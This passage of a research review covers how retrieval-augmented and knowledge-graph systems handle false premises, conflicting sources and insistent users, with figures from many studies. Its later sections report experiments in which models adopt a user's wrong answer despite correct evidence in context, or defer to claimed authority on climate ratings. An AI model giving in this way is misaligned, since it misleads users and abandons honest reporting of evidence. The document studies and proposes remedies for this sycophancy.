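The remaining answers matched neither version. An exact query would have returned the altered answer every time, provided that the translation was right.

Most errors on altered graphs arose in the final step. In 75–86% of GPT-4.1-nano's failures, the system had found a path that led to the altered answer, but the model did not use it properly. Knowledge from the model's training explains only some of these failures. On the slightly altered graph with Graph-Constrained Reasoning, for example, 10% of answers were the real ones and 26% were neither real nor altered. When the system found a correct path, the model also followed the altered graph about as often when it knew the real answer (72% of questions) as when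 it didn't (67%).

A larger model was not clearly better. Dell'Oro tested the full GPT-4.1 on only 86 questions because of its cost. With Reasoning on Graphs and meaningless strings, it gave the real answer on 57% of those questions and the string on 14%. Think-on-Graph failed too often for a useful comparison, since GPT-4.1-nano found no path on 77% of questions and GPT-4.1 found none on 50%. The scoring also marked some acceptable answers wrong. Dell'Oro examined 100 answers marked wrong in the test without a graph and found that 44 were acceptable, and that the benchmark's answer list was incomplete, wrong or out of date.

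A system can allow the model to name only entities that appear in the retrieved part of the graph. This prevents the model from inventing entities, but it can still pick the wrong one. Sawczyn and colleagues restricted Llama-4-Scout this way, with "unknown" as the only other option. On the test questions of three benchmarks, 46–63% of its responses were entities not listed as correct answers, and 6–23% were abstentions.

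KG-Guard is a small graph-based network for detecting these mistakes. It receives the retrieved graph, the question and the proposed answers, and classifies each answer as right or wrong based on its position in the graph and the facts around it. On WebQSP it scored 82.0 in F1, which combines the share of wrong answers it catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Marking every answer as wrong would score 65.9, and GPT-5-mini as a judge scored at most 59.2.

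On the other two benchmarks, KG-Guard's scores of 87.4 and 84.3 look less impressive, because over 71% of the proposed answers were wrong and marking them all wrong would score 83.5. The gap is wider on a measure of how well the network ranks answers by risk, at 94.2 against 71.7 and 90.0 against 71.6.

Sawczyn and colleagues also sent the warnings back to the answering model for up to five more attempts. The share of questions with exactly the right set of answers rose from 42.8% to 60.4% on WebQSP, and by similar amounts on the other datasets. These attempts all used the same part of the graph, so they could not recover an answer that the first search had missed. The network needs retraining for each combination of answering model and search method. Because it takes the question as input along with the graph, a false claim in the question might also affect its output, but the experiments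 did not test this.

### Correct, reached and supported answers

An answer can match the graph without coming from it, just as a model can cite a passage it did not use. In *Clearing the FoG*, Sun and colleagues study agents, which are language models that query a graph over several turns, and distinguish three properties of their answers. An answer is correct if it matches the accepted one, reached if the accepted answer appears among the entities the graph returned, and supported if the retrieved triples are enough to derive it.

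Suppose a customer asks for the refund period on order 812. The answer depends on two triples, one linking the order to the standard policy and one giving that policy's refund period as 30 days. An agent that looks up only the standard policy may answer "30 days". That answer is correct and reached, but it is not supported, because the agent never checked which policy covers the order. The same shortcut would give a wrong answer for an order under the clearance policy.

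Sun and colleagues found such gaps in existing agents. On GTSQA, a Wikidata benchmark that lists the triples supporting each answer, an agent called Plan-on-Graph answered 39.3% of questions correctly, but its query results contained the accepted answer for only 35.7% of questions. At least 9.2% of its correct answers were therefore missing from its query results. KG-R1, an agent trained to answer correctly, failed to retrieve 46% of the supporting triples.

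Their remedy, FoG, builds training questions whose evidence is known from the start. It begins with a simple question, such as "What is the refund period of the standard policy?", and the triple that answers it. It then replaces a named entity with a description that only another triple can resolve, so the question becomes "What is the refund period of the policy that covers order 812?" Each replacement adds its triple to the list of required evidence, and software checks that this list still yields the answer.

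During training, the agent earns a reward for a correct answer, for reaching the answer and for valid queries. FoG adds a reward for evidence coverage:

coverage = required triples that the agent retrieved / all required triples

The agent earns a reward only the first time it retrieves each triple. When it earned a reward for every retrieval, the share of queries that re-fetched required triples rose from 8.6% to 29.4%, and coverage fell.

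On GTSQA, adding the evidence reward to training raised coverage from 51.4% to 58.6% and correct answers from 47.0% to 50.5%. The full system also did better than KG-R1 built on the same base model, which scored 54.1% and 47.7%, but it still missed about two-fifths of the supporting triples. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the agent used the triples when it wrote the answer, which the altered-fact test by Abbas and colleagues could settle.

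### Checking a sentence against the graph

A system can use the graph to check a user's claims as well as answer questions. To check "Refunds run for 60 days", it turns the sentence into a triple, looks up the same subject and relation in the graph, and compares the user's 60 days with the stored 30 days. Real sentences are often harder to convert into triples because they combine several facts, deny something or describe an entity without naming it.

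In 2023, Kim and colleagues published FactKG, a dataset for this task. It contains 108,675 claims about DBpedia, each labelled as supported or refuted and paired with all triples one step away from the entities it mentions. The best system in their paper chose the right label for 77.65% of test claims. In 2024, Opsahl reached 93.49% by training BERT, a small language model from 2018, on each claim together with its triples written out as text.

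*Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization* (Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness, 2026) repeated Opsahl's test with BERT, which scored 92.68%. Two networks that worked on the graph's structure scored about 70%. On claims containing a negation, those two scored 48–51%, no better than guessing, while BERT scored 91.7%. The researchers suggest that a network that passes information along existing links has trouble detecting missing ones.

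They also tested two general-purpose models on 300 claims, first with the claim alone and then with the triples. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 71.67% to 84.33%, and GPT-4.1-mini's rose from 74.67% to 84.00%. The triples may not account for the whole gain, because the prompts that included them also told the models to reason step by step and cite the triples they used. Even when given the relevant part of the graph, both models got about 16% of the claims wrong.

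None of these tests involves user pressure. A FactKG claim is a standalone sentence to label, with no user who believes it, takes it for granted or disputes the verdict. The experiments by Dell'Oro, Sawczyn and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues have no such user either. Models may therefore make more errors in conversations like the one about the refund than in these tests.

### When graph and text disagree

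A company may keep both a knowledge graph and help pages, and the two can conflict. If the graph gives 30 days and an old help page gives 60, a model that receives both has to choose. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, tested 12 models on such conflicts. They took 802 questions that the graph and the text could each answer alone, then replaced the right answer in one source with a plausible wrong one. They warned the models in the prompt that the evidence might be inconsistent.

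When both sources were right, GPT-5.1 gave exactly the right set of answers on 87.3% of questions. This fell to 51.9% when the text was wrong and to 32.1% when the triples were wrong. All 12 models lost more accuracy from wrong triples than from wrong text, which suggests that they give extra weight to short, explicit facts. Some failures came from combining answers from both sources. For example, GPT-4o listed two cities as the place where Richard Nixon died, one from each source.

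Zhao and colleagues write that wrong triples also did more harm than wrong text on another 430 questions that required combining the two sources. In their figures for exactly correct answers, ten of the 12 models lost more percentage points when the text was wrong, but they also started from higher scores in that test, so the two losses are hard to compare.

Asking the models to reason step by step helped 11 of the 12 when the triples were wrong. When the text was wrong, it helped the stronger models but misled some weaker ones, which often cited the text's greater detail as the reason for their choice. Another method had a model list every candidate answer with an explanation before choosing one. On the 802 questions, this raised GPT-4o's score from 32.7% to 43.1% when the triples were wrong, but lowered it from 46.6% to 41.9% when the text was wrong. In both cases, the change in method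 seems to have shifted reliance from one source to the other without making the model better at identifying which was right.

The models had little information to work with, because a bare triple does not include a fact's provenance, the record of who entered it, when, and on what grounds. Wikidata stores provenance by treating each fact as a statement with additional fields. References name the source and often the date an editor consulted it. Qualifiers can give the period for which the fact holds, and a rank can mark one value as preferred or another as deprecated.

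In the company's graph, one statement could give the period as 30 days, cite the current policy page and be valid from 1 January. Another could give 60 days, cite last year's page and be valid until 31 December. A query for the period in force today would return only the 30-day statement, and the assistant could cite its source. If the graph also contained a customer's claim, it would list the customer as the source, and the query could exclude it. However, a reference shows only where a fact came from, and editors can cite a poor source or none. Systems that reduce each statement to a plain triple before giving it to a language model discard the reference too.

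## How does a false premise in the question distort what is retrieved?

A text search ranks passages by how closely they match the question, including any false premise in it. When a customer asks "Which form do I need for my 60-day refund?", the term "60-day" influences which pages the support assistant reads.

The invented scores below compare this question with a neutral version. A higher score means a closer match.

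| Stored passage | "Which form do I need for a refund?" | "Which form do I need for my 60-day refund?" |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy: refunds within 30 days, form R1 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Last year's policy: refunds within 60 days, form R2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Warranty page: claims within 60 days, claim form | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Delivery times | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Suppose the system gives the language model the two highest-scoring passages. For the neutral question, the model receives both policies and can use their dates to determine which one applies. For the question with the false premise, it receives last year's policy and the warranty page. The current policy ranks third, so the model receives nothing that contradicts the customer. It may name form R2 and cite a real page for it.

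A passage can score highly and still contradict the question. A page headed "We no longer offer 60-day refunds" would closely match the customer's question and also correct the mistake. The damage therefore depends on what the store contains, and it is greatest when some pages repeat or resemble the error and no page denies it. Pages often exist to debunk popular myths, but rarely to correct one customer's faulty memory.

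Ravishankara calls the tendency to retrieve evidence for the user's premise "retrieval sycophancy". One of his examples is the question "What are the health benefits of eating glass?" A search for similar text may favour satire, old myths or figurative uses of the phrase because they contain the same words. A language model may then treat them as evidence that eating glass is healthy.

### Reworded search questions

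In *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how biased wording affects RAG systems. They took 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and had GPT-4o reword them without changing the correct answers. A third of the new versions contained a false belief about a person or thing, such as a question that called the Mona Lisa Michelangelo's portrait and asked who painted it. Another third contained a false claim about history, quantities or causes, as in "Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?" The remaining third only added an irrelevant sentence, for example about the eyes of the mantis shrimp.

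A small language model, Qwen-3-8B, wrote the answers from passages that different methods had selected:

| Method of selecting passages | Correct answers, original questions | Correct answers, reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25) | 32.4% | 28.0% |
| Embeddings (Contriever) | 45.8% | 39.5% |
| Embeddings, then a reranker trained on relevance | 46.1% | 40.9% |
| Embeddings, then GPT-4o as reranker | 54.5% | 51.0% |

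Each method lost between 3.5 and 6.3 percentage points. False premises in the search explain only part of this loss, because a third of the reworded questions contained no false premise. The answering model also read the reworded question, so it could have made a mistake even if the search had returned the same passages.

Liu and colleagues also checked where passages containing the correct answer ranked. For 2,728 of the reworded questions, the first 100 results included at least one such passage. The reranker trained on relevance put one first for only 36.5% of these questions, and in the top five for 66.8%. A system that used only the top five passages would therefore have discarded the answer for a third of these questions, even though its search had found it. Some of these misses would probably also have occurred with the original wording.

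### News questions with one wrong detail

The commercial chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested lost far more accuracy than this when a question contained a false premise. The tests ran for 14 days in February 2026 and used 2,100 questions, 25 a day from each of six BBC services in different languages. On these ordinary questions, Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and GPT-4o mini 69.0%. The questions were multiple-choice, and in a one-day comparison accuracy fell by 16–17 points when the chatbots had to write their own answers.

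Even without false premises, 71.5% of the mistakes on these questions came from failing to find the right source. Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors into categories by majority vote. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot had found no adequate source, and in another 32.7%, it had found a source on the right topic that gave different details. Only 3.3% of the errors came from misreading the right source.

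For example, a BBC Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant mariners at 7%. English-language sources gave 10–12%, and models that found those sources based their answers on them. The categories are approximate, since all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. The language model can also cause a failed search, because it helps write the query and choose the sources.

For the test of false premises, Gemini 3 Flash altered one detail in each of 100 questions about US and Canadian news. One question stated that all nine people missing after an avalanche near Lake Tahoe were dead, then asked who was in the group of six survivors. The BBC article had described the nine victims, not the survivors. One answer option repeated that description, "Six friends (including a pair of sisters) and three mountain guides", which adds up to nine people rather than six. The correct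 answer was "Insufficient information to answer".

The researchers left out Gemini 3 Flash because it had written the questions, and GPT-4o mini because it was already much weaker on ordinary ones. They scored the remaining four on whether they flagged or corrected the false premise in their reasoning, and on whether they chose the right option:

| Chatbot | Noticed the false premise | Chose the right option |
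|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The same chatbots had scored 88–96% on accurate questions, and guessing at random among the six options would give about 17%. GPT-5 missed the false premise, and so accepted it, in 64% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro, which detected it most often, still accepted it in 20%.

The chatbots rank differently in the two columns. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that noticing a false premise and recovering the right answer are partly separate abilities. They suggest that Grok 4 often retrieved the right information without recognising that the question was misleading, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet often recognised this but failed to find the correct alternative or chose a wrong option.

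However, the right option in this test was to abstain, so the second column may reflect a chatbot's willingness to abstain more than its ability to find the facts. In the Project 2025 question, for example, a chatbot could point out that the 53% figure did not come from the Heritage Foundation and still choose 53%. It would get credit for noticing the false premise but not for its answer, even though its explanation would have told the user what was wrong. Grok 4, by contrast, abstained on at least 11 questions without noticing the false premise. A user would learn from such a reply that the question had no clear answer, but not why.

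We also can't tell from these scores whether the false premises distorted the searches. One chatbot might have searched for the survivors and found nothing useful, while another might have found the right article but applied its description of the victims to the survivors, as the question's wording suggested. Both would get the same score. The test was also small and used alterations designed to mislead, so its percentages don't estimate how often chatbots fail in everyday use. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

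### Missed evidence and ignored evidence

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested several newer models and recorded their searches as well as their answers. As search agents, the models issued their own searches, chose which results to open and decided when to answer. Each question came with its own collection of 19–29 very short documents about invented people and events, which made it hard for the models to answer from parametric knowledge.

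Each agent answered the same questions with and without a wrong hypothesis from the user. It could make up to eight searches and document openings in total. Xiao and Yu compared how often the agents answered correctly and how often a document supporting the correct answer appeared in their search results:

| Model | Accuracy lost with the wrong hypothesis (points) | Drop in how often correct evidence appeared (points) |
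|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

A negative number means a slight improvement. The two GPT-5.6 models often failed to find the correct evidence when the user supplied a wrong hypothesis. They may have searched for the user's candidate by name, and a keyword search would then mostly return documents about that candidate. For MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the evidence appeared as often with the wrong hypothesis as without it, so their additional mistakes came later, when they chose which documents to open or which to believe. The three larger Claude models lost no accuracy.

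A better search would therefore help the GPT-5.6 models most. It would do little for Claude Haiku 4.5 unless the model also made better use of what it found. The experiment isolates these steps well, but its tiny collections and simple keyword search differ from the open web. A user's explicit hypothesis may also have a different effect from a premise hidden in a question.

A false premise can affect the answer even if the right document stays in the results, because it can change which document comes first. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu gave agents the same first page of results in two orders. On that page, one document supported the right answer, one supported a wrong answer and one was neutral. Putting the wrong document first made the wrong answer 7.6 to 66 percentage points more common in the nine models with a clear effect. When the models received all the evidence in full without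 having to search, order had a detectable effect in only one of the ten. Naphade's small effect of document order came from a similar setting, with every document already in the prompt.

Some agents probably stopped looking too early. Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 runs in which it opened the document supporting the right one, but it did in 43% of the 142 runs in which it didn't open that document. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66% of runs even when it had opened the supporting document. These figures are slightly uncertain because the scoring counted any incorrect reply that mentioned the wrong answer as giving it.

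### Searching for counter-evidence

One remedy is to search for evidence against an answer before giving it. Ravishankara's FVA-RAG does this in three phases:

1. **Draft.** The system searches with the user's question in the normal way and writes a draft answer.
2. **Search for contradictions.** A language model reads the question and the draft and writes new queries intended to find evidence that the draft is wrong. The system searches the same store with these queries.
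3. **Verdict.** A classifier estimates, for each new passage, the probability that it contradicts the draft. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, the system rewrites the answer using both sets of passages. Otherwise it keeps the draft.

As a formula, with p_j as the probability that passage j contradicts the draft:

s = max_j p_j, and the system rewrites the draft if s ≥ 0.5

Suppose the support assistant's draft tells the customer to use form R2 for a 60-day refund. A query such as "60-day refunds discontinued" or "changes to refund period" could retrieve the 30-day clause that the first search ranked too low. If the classifier gives the clause a probability of 0.9, the assistant rewrites its answer and corrects the customer.

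Because the rule uses the maximum, a single passage can trigger a rewrite. This helps when only one stored page is right, but an outdated page can also trigger a rewrite. If another customer's draft correctly gives 30 days, a search for contradictions may find last year's 60-day policy. The language model must then choose between the two policies.

Ravishankara tested FVA-RAG on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions. GPT-4o wrote the answers for FVA-RAG and for versions of Self-RAG and Corrective RAG that used prompts instead of specially trained models. All three searched stored collections of web snippets, one ordinary and one with additional counter-evidence.

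| Method | Correct answers, ordinary collection | Correct answers, collection with more counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG (prompted) | 71.11% | 72.22% |
| Corrective RAG (prompted) | 71.36% | 73.93% |
| FVA-RAG | 79.80% | 80.05% |

FVA-RAG rewrote 24.5% of its drafts with the ordinary collection and 29.3% with the second. With the second collection, it correctly answered 124 questions that Self-RAG got wrong, but it got 60 wrong that Self-RAG answered correctly.

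The category results suggest that the search for contradictions does not explain all of FVA-RAG's advantage over Self-RAG. On 21 questions about myths and fairy tales, Self-RAG gave 10 correct answers and FVA-RAG gave 18, but FVA-RAG rewrote only five of its drafts. Even if all five rewrites were right, 13 of the 16 unchanged drafts must also have been right, which is more than Self-RAG's total. On 26 questions about the paranormal, FVA-RAG gave eight more correct answers than Self-RAG with only six rewrites. The results don't include how many of FVA-RAG's drafts were right before it looked for contradictions.

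The experiment also had no version without retrieval. GPT-4o may have learned in training that many of these misconceptions are false, and could then answer without any documents. GPT-4o also judged the answers against the benchmark's reference answers, so it may have favoured wording like its own, although it judged every method in the same way.

FVA-RAG has one author, Ravishankara, who has not released the two collections, so others cannot repeat the test exactly. The file name of the richer collection includes "withkill", and Ravishankara calls searches for evidence against the draft "kill queries", so the file may contain results from FVA-RAG's own searches. That would favour FVA-RAG over the other methods, though it probably made little difference to the scores, since FVA-RAG did almost as well with the ordinary collection.

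TruthfulQA is also a favourable test for this remedy because people have written a great deal to refute the misconceptions it covers. Many of its questions also ask whether a claim is true instead of presupposing it, for example whether doctors recommend defibrillation for a flatline. A search for evidence against the Heritage Foundation's 53% figure might find nothing, since there may be no article denying it. The system would have to find the original report and detect that it names another organisation.

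*FALCA* (2026) addresses this gap more directly in its instructions to a search agent that attacks the answer another agent proposes. This agent must look for refuting evidence before supporting evidence, and must open authoritative pages before relying on them to reject an answer. It must also consider whether the proposed answer rests on a wrong assumption and, if so, suggest different searches. The instructions also distinguish a contradiction from missing evidence, as the open-world reading of a graph does.

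Xiao and Yu instructed agents to look for counter-evidence or to read both sides. In some cases, the agents opened more counter-evidence but became less accurate. In others, they became more accurate while opening about as much counter-evidence as before. How often an agent opens opposing documents is therefore a poor measure of whether such an instruction works.

### Showing both sides

Other systems retrieve evidence for and against a claim without first writing a draft. CIBER, the system in *LLM-based Corroborating and Refuting Evidence Retrieval for Scientific Claim Verification* (2025), searches for publications relevant to a scientist's claim and checks the claim against each one. It can then show the scientist the publications it most confidently classifies as supporting or refuting the claim.

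In health research, where studies may disagree, the question "Does supplement X prevent disease Y?" can bring up mostly the trials that found a benefit, even though it doesn't assert that the supplement works. Wan, Venditti and colleagues studied this kind of confirmation bias in RAG systems in a 2025 manuscript, *Retrieving Facts or Reinforcing Beliefs?* According to a Monash University summary, they showed that these systems can favour evidence that fits a question's framing and retrieve too little that refutes it. The university's plans for a follow-up project include rewriting queries to find opposing evidence and reranking the results to balance the two sides.

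Retrieving equal numbers of passages on each side can also mislead. If 20 sound trials find no benefit and one weak trial finds some, an answer based on one passage from each side would make the question look undecided. The Monash project plans to compare the balance of the retrieved evidence with that of the underlying literature, which would reveal this problem.

### Training a reranker to resist false premises

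The reranker that Liu and colleagues developed favours passages that help a model answer correctly despite a biased question. To create its training data, they wrote several biased versions of each question and had a language model answer every version using one candidate passage at a time. Each passage received a score:

score of passage d = biased versions answered correctly with d / all biased versions

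If a model reads the 30-day clause and gives the right refund period for four out of five biased questions, the clause scores 0.8. A page that leads the model to repeat the customer's mistake every time scores 0. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to predict these scores from a question and a passage, so the finished system does not need to test each passage five times.

With this reranker, Qwen-3-8B answered 53.9% of the original questions and 52.6% of the reworded ones correctly, a loss of 1.3 points. Among the reworded questions whose first 100 results included a passage containing the right answer, the new reranker ranked such a passage first for 48.3%, compared with 36.5% for the reranker trained on relevance. The new reranker took about 0.2 seconds per question, while GPT-4o took about 20 seconds and gave slightly lower accuracy on the reworded questions.

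The scores also helped the system decide when to abstain. When it declined to answer the 20% of reworded questions with the lowest scores, accuracy on the rest rose to 62.0%, and when it declined the lowest-scoring half, accuracy rose to 78.0%.

However, the biased questions in the test followed the same three patterns as those in the training data, although different language models wrote each set. When Liu and colleagues removed false beliefs about people and things from the training data, accuracy on such questions fell from 50.2% to 45.4%. The reranker may therefore offer less protection against kinds of bias absent from its training data. On TruthfulQA, where the questions do not follow these patterns, it scored 47.0%, barely above GPT-4o's 46.5%.

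The reranker also can't add passages that the first search missed. For 882 of the 3,610 reworded questions, none of the first 100 results contained the correct answer. The wording of the user's question can still influence which passages the reranker selects because, unlike the filter that scores web domains by authority, it takes the question as input along with each passage.

### Checking the premise before answering

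A system can also look for false premises before it tries to answer. The benchmarks CREPE (2022) and FreshQA (2023) test models on a mix of ordinary questions and questions that contain false premises. Kaplan's CO-OP checked a question's presumptions only after its query had returned nothing. A RAG system can't rely on an empty result as a signal, because a text search almost always returns something.

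For "Which form do I need for my 60-day refund?", a premise checker would first list the customer's assumptions, including that the refund period is 60 days. It would then turn this premise into a neutral question, "How long is the refund period?", and search for the answer. The number 60 no longer affects the ranking, so the current policy has a better chance of coming first. The assistant can then correct the customer before it looks up the form. If the checker instead searched for "refund period is 60 days", the number would affect the ranking again.

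Many questions contain no false premise, so a checker must also avoid objecting to sound questions. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak false-premise checks make systems worse at answering questions in general. In the design it describes, a model first classifies whether the question contains a false premise. If it detects one, it is told in a second prompt that the question contains at least one false assumption and is asked to explain it. If the detection was wrong, the model is therefore asked to explain an error that does not exist.

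The number of false alarms can easily exceed the number of real corrections. If 50 of 1,000 customers' questions contain a false premise, and the checker catches 80% of these but also objects to 10% of the sound questions, it will make 40 justified corrections and 95 unjustified ones. To reduce this risk, the assistant could correct a customer only when it has found a passage or fact that settles the matter, such as the current 30-day clause. If it found nothing either way, it could say that it could not confirm the 60-day period.

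Some premises can't be checked at the start because they depend on something the system still has to look up. A customer might ask, "Which form do I need for a 60-day refund under the policy that covers order 812?" The system has to find out which policy covers the order before it can tell whether 60 days is wrong. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) contains questions of this type for testing search agents. The earlier steps in each question are factually valid and lead to the person or thing that the question makes a false assumption about. Its guidelines recommend wording the questions as a normal user would, which makes the false premise harder to notice. An agent that checks premises only before its first search would miss it. In the refund example, the agent would not yet know which policy to check.

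## Does a model keep to the evidence when the user disputes it?

Suppose the search has succeeded and the 30-day clause is in the context, but the customer still insists on 60 days. To learn whether the clause keeps the assistant from agreeing, an experimenter has to vary the evidence and the user pressure separately. That takes at least four versions of the conversation: with and without the clause, and with and without the insistence. The experimenter can then work out how much accuracy the pressure costs at each level of evidence:

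cost of pressure = accuracy with a neutral user − accuracy with an insisting user

In a hypothetical result, the assistant without the clause is right 60% of the time with a neutral customer and 20% of the time with an insistent one. With the clause, the figures are 95% and 55%. The assistant is right more often because the clause gives it the answer, but the customer's insistence still lowers accuracy by 40 points, so the assistant is no better at keeping to the answer under pressure.

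### Disputed climate ratings

Koneru and colleagues tested every combination of four levels of evidence and four kinds of user. They used the National Climate Assessment, a scientific report that the US Congress requires, which rates confidence in its findings as very high, high, medium or low. The researchers took 770 claims from the report's fourth and fifth editions and asked 19 open models, with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, which rating each claim deserved. They counted the report's own rating as correct.

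The models saw one of these prompts:

- the claim alone
- the claim and a summary of the evidence for it
- the same, plus a description of research gaps and uncertainties
- all of this, plus the report's explanation of its confidence rating

The user was neutral, stated a belief in a wrong rating, doubted the right one, or cited experts who disagreed with it. A user who was not neutral always argued for the opposite end of the scale: "low" for claims that the report rated high or very high, and "very high" for the rest. The models could not write out their reasoning or abstain. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the letters A to D and took the most likely letter as its answer.

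When the user cited experts, extra evidence had very different effects on different models:

| Evidence in the prompt | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 4.3% | 7.4% | 28.3% | 26.9% |
| With supporting evidence | 38.1% | 26.6% | 24.0% | 16.6% |
| With research gaps as well | 35.8% | 29.2% | 19.4% | 11.7% |
| With the confidence explanation as well | 58.6% | 56.5% | 49.6% | 47.3% |

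Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B improved greatly with the supporting evidence. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B became less accurate as the prompt grew, until the last addition.

The explanation, added last, describes the confidence in the claim in the report's standard terms, so a model often only has to find the phrase "high confidence" and choose the matching letter. We can therefore infer little from the jump in the bottom row about whether a model can weigh evidence against a user. Even so, surprisingly many answers were wrong. Qwen2.5-32B, one of the largest models in the test, reached only 66.5% with the full text and a user who cited experts.

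Describing research gaps in the prompt may make a model more likely to side with the user against the evidence, because the gaps seem to support the user. If the prompt lists what scientists don't yet know but leaves out why they were confident anyway, a user who says the rating should be low can appear to be right. Koneru and colleagues suggest that such isolated signs of uncertainty make it easier to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour. Research gaps are also real grounds for lower confidence, so not every shift away from the official rating is pure deference.

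The gaps can't explain the whole decline, however. Gemma-3-12B lost 15.2 points between the first and third rows, 10.3 of them before the prompt mentioned any gaps. For Llama-3.1-8B, the supporting evidence alone accounts for about half of the loss. Adding the gaps lowered Mistral-7B's score by only 2.3 points and raised Qwen2.5-7B's by 2.6.

The smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, appears to be the steadiest, but probably only because it gave nearly the same answer regardless of the claim or the user's view. With the claim alone, it scored 54.2% (about 417 correct) both when the user was neutral and when the user cited experts. The report rates 415 of the 770 claims "high", so answering "high" every time would score 53.9%. A count of the model's answers by label would show whether it did nearly that.

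Under the appeal to authority, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B scored lower than a constant answer of "high" would have, even with the fullest text, and Mistral-7B scored less than five points higher.

At the other extreme, Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 0.0% when they had only the claim and the user cited experts. Always answering "low" would have been right for 13 claims, so a score of zero suggests that these models agreed with the user whether the user pushed for a higher or a lower rating. In every condition, Gemma-3-4B also concentrated its probabilities at least as tightly as a model that puts 90% on one rating and 10% on the next. A system that abstains when the model seems unsure would not have caught such errors.

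Accuracy doesn't reveal whether wrong answers moved all the way to the user's position. Koneru and colleagues therefore also calculated the ranked probability score, which penalises distant errors more than near ones:

RPS = Σ_k (P_k − T_k)²

- k runs over the first three of the four ratings, in order.
- P_k is the total probability that the model gives to the ratings up to and including k.
- T_k is 1 if the right rating is k or comes before it, and 0 otherwise.

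If the right rating is "high", complete certainty in "medium" scores 1 and complete certainty in "low" scores 2. The scores rose in the most damaging conditions, which means the models' answers moved further from the report's rating as well as becoming wrong more often.

The models were vulnerable to different kinds of pushback. When they were given only the claim, the appeal to authority lowered Mistral-7B's score by 48.6 points but Llama-3.1-8B's by only 3.5. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by 17.1 points when the user merely doubted the rating.

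Some of these answers may show obedience more than belief. The pressure prompts in the paper's appendix end with "Please rate it accordingly", which a model could interpret as an instruction to use the user's rating. A system built to answer from evidence should still refuse.

### Passages that contain the answer

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) used questions with one right answer from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 difficult questions that require several linked facts. The benchmark comes with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and human labellers have marked which ones help with each question and which contain the answer.

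Four open models first answered the questions without documents. Whenever a model gave a wrong answer, the researchers used it as the false claim in later conversations with that model. This left 709 questions and 1,843 model-question pairs. In three versions of the conversation, the claim appeared as a hedged guess by the assistant, a confident answer by the assistant, or a user's message that read "I'm certain the answer is X. Please confirm it." A fourth version contained no claim.

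The researchers combined these versions with four levels of evidence. The model received no passages, neutral passages on the topic that contained neither the right answer nor the claim, partial evidence from relevant documents that lacked the answer, or complete evidence. Complete evidence was at most 3,000 words long and always included a passage with the right answer. The passages for a given question stayed the same whether or not the conversation contained the claim.

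With complete evidence, the insisting user made little difference to two of the models and a large difference to the others:

| Model | Correct, no claim | Correct, insisting user | Change in points (95% interval) | Gave the user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 93.7% | 90.2% | −3.5 (−7.4 to 0.0) | 1.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5% | 94.1% | −2.4 (−3.9 to −1.1) | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9% | 82.4% | −12.6 (−15.8 to −9.5) | 4.7% |
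| Nemotron 3 Nano | 73.2% | 40.3% | −32.9 (−37.3 to −28.7) | 49.1% |

Nemotron answered 383 questions correctly when the user made no claim. Given the same passages and a user's claim, it switched to the user's answer on 166 of them. This is factual sycophancy in the strict sense, because the model could find the right answer in the evidence.

The loss for gpt-oss looks different. When the user insisted, it failed on 67 questions that it had otherwise answered correctly. It abstained on 34 of them, switched to the user's answer on 19, gave some other wrong answer on 12, and didn't commit to a single answer on two. In the refund example, abstaining would mean telling the customer that the period is unclear even though the clause is in the prompt.

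Far more answers followed the user when the passages did not contain the right answer. These are the adoption rates with the insisting user:

| Model | No passages | On topic, answer absent | Partial evidence | Complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 69.1% | 18.2% | 12.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.1% | 23.9% | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 34.3% | 22.0% | 23.2% | 4.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 94.5% | 92.5% | 84.8% | 49.1% |

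In the first column, the claim was the answer the model had given without documents, so this column does not measure sycophancy. In the second column, the model has text on the right subject but no support for the claim, so it should abstain. Nemotron almost never did. Gemma and Qwen3.5 often abstained, which is the main reason their rates are so much lower. Across the four models, 83.2% of the responses that committed to an answer in this condition gave the user's answer.

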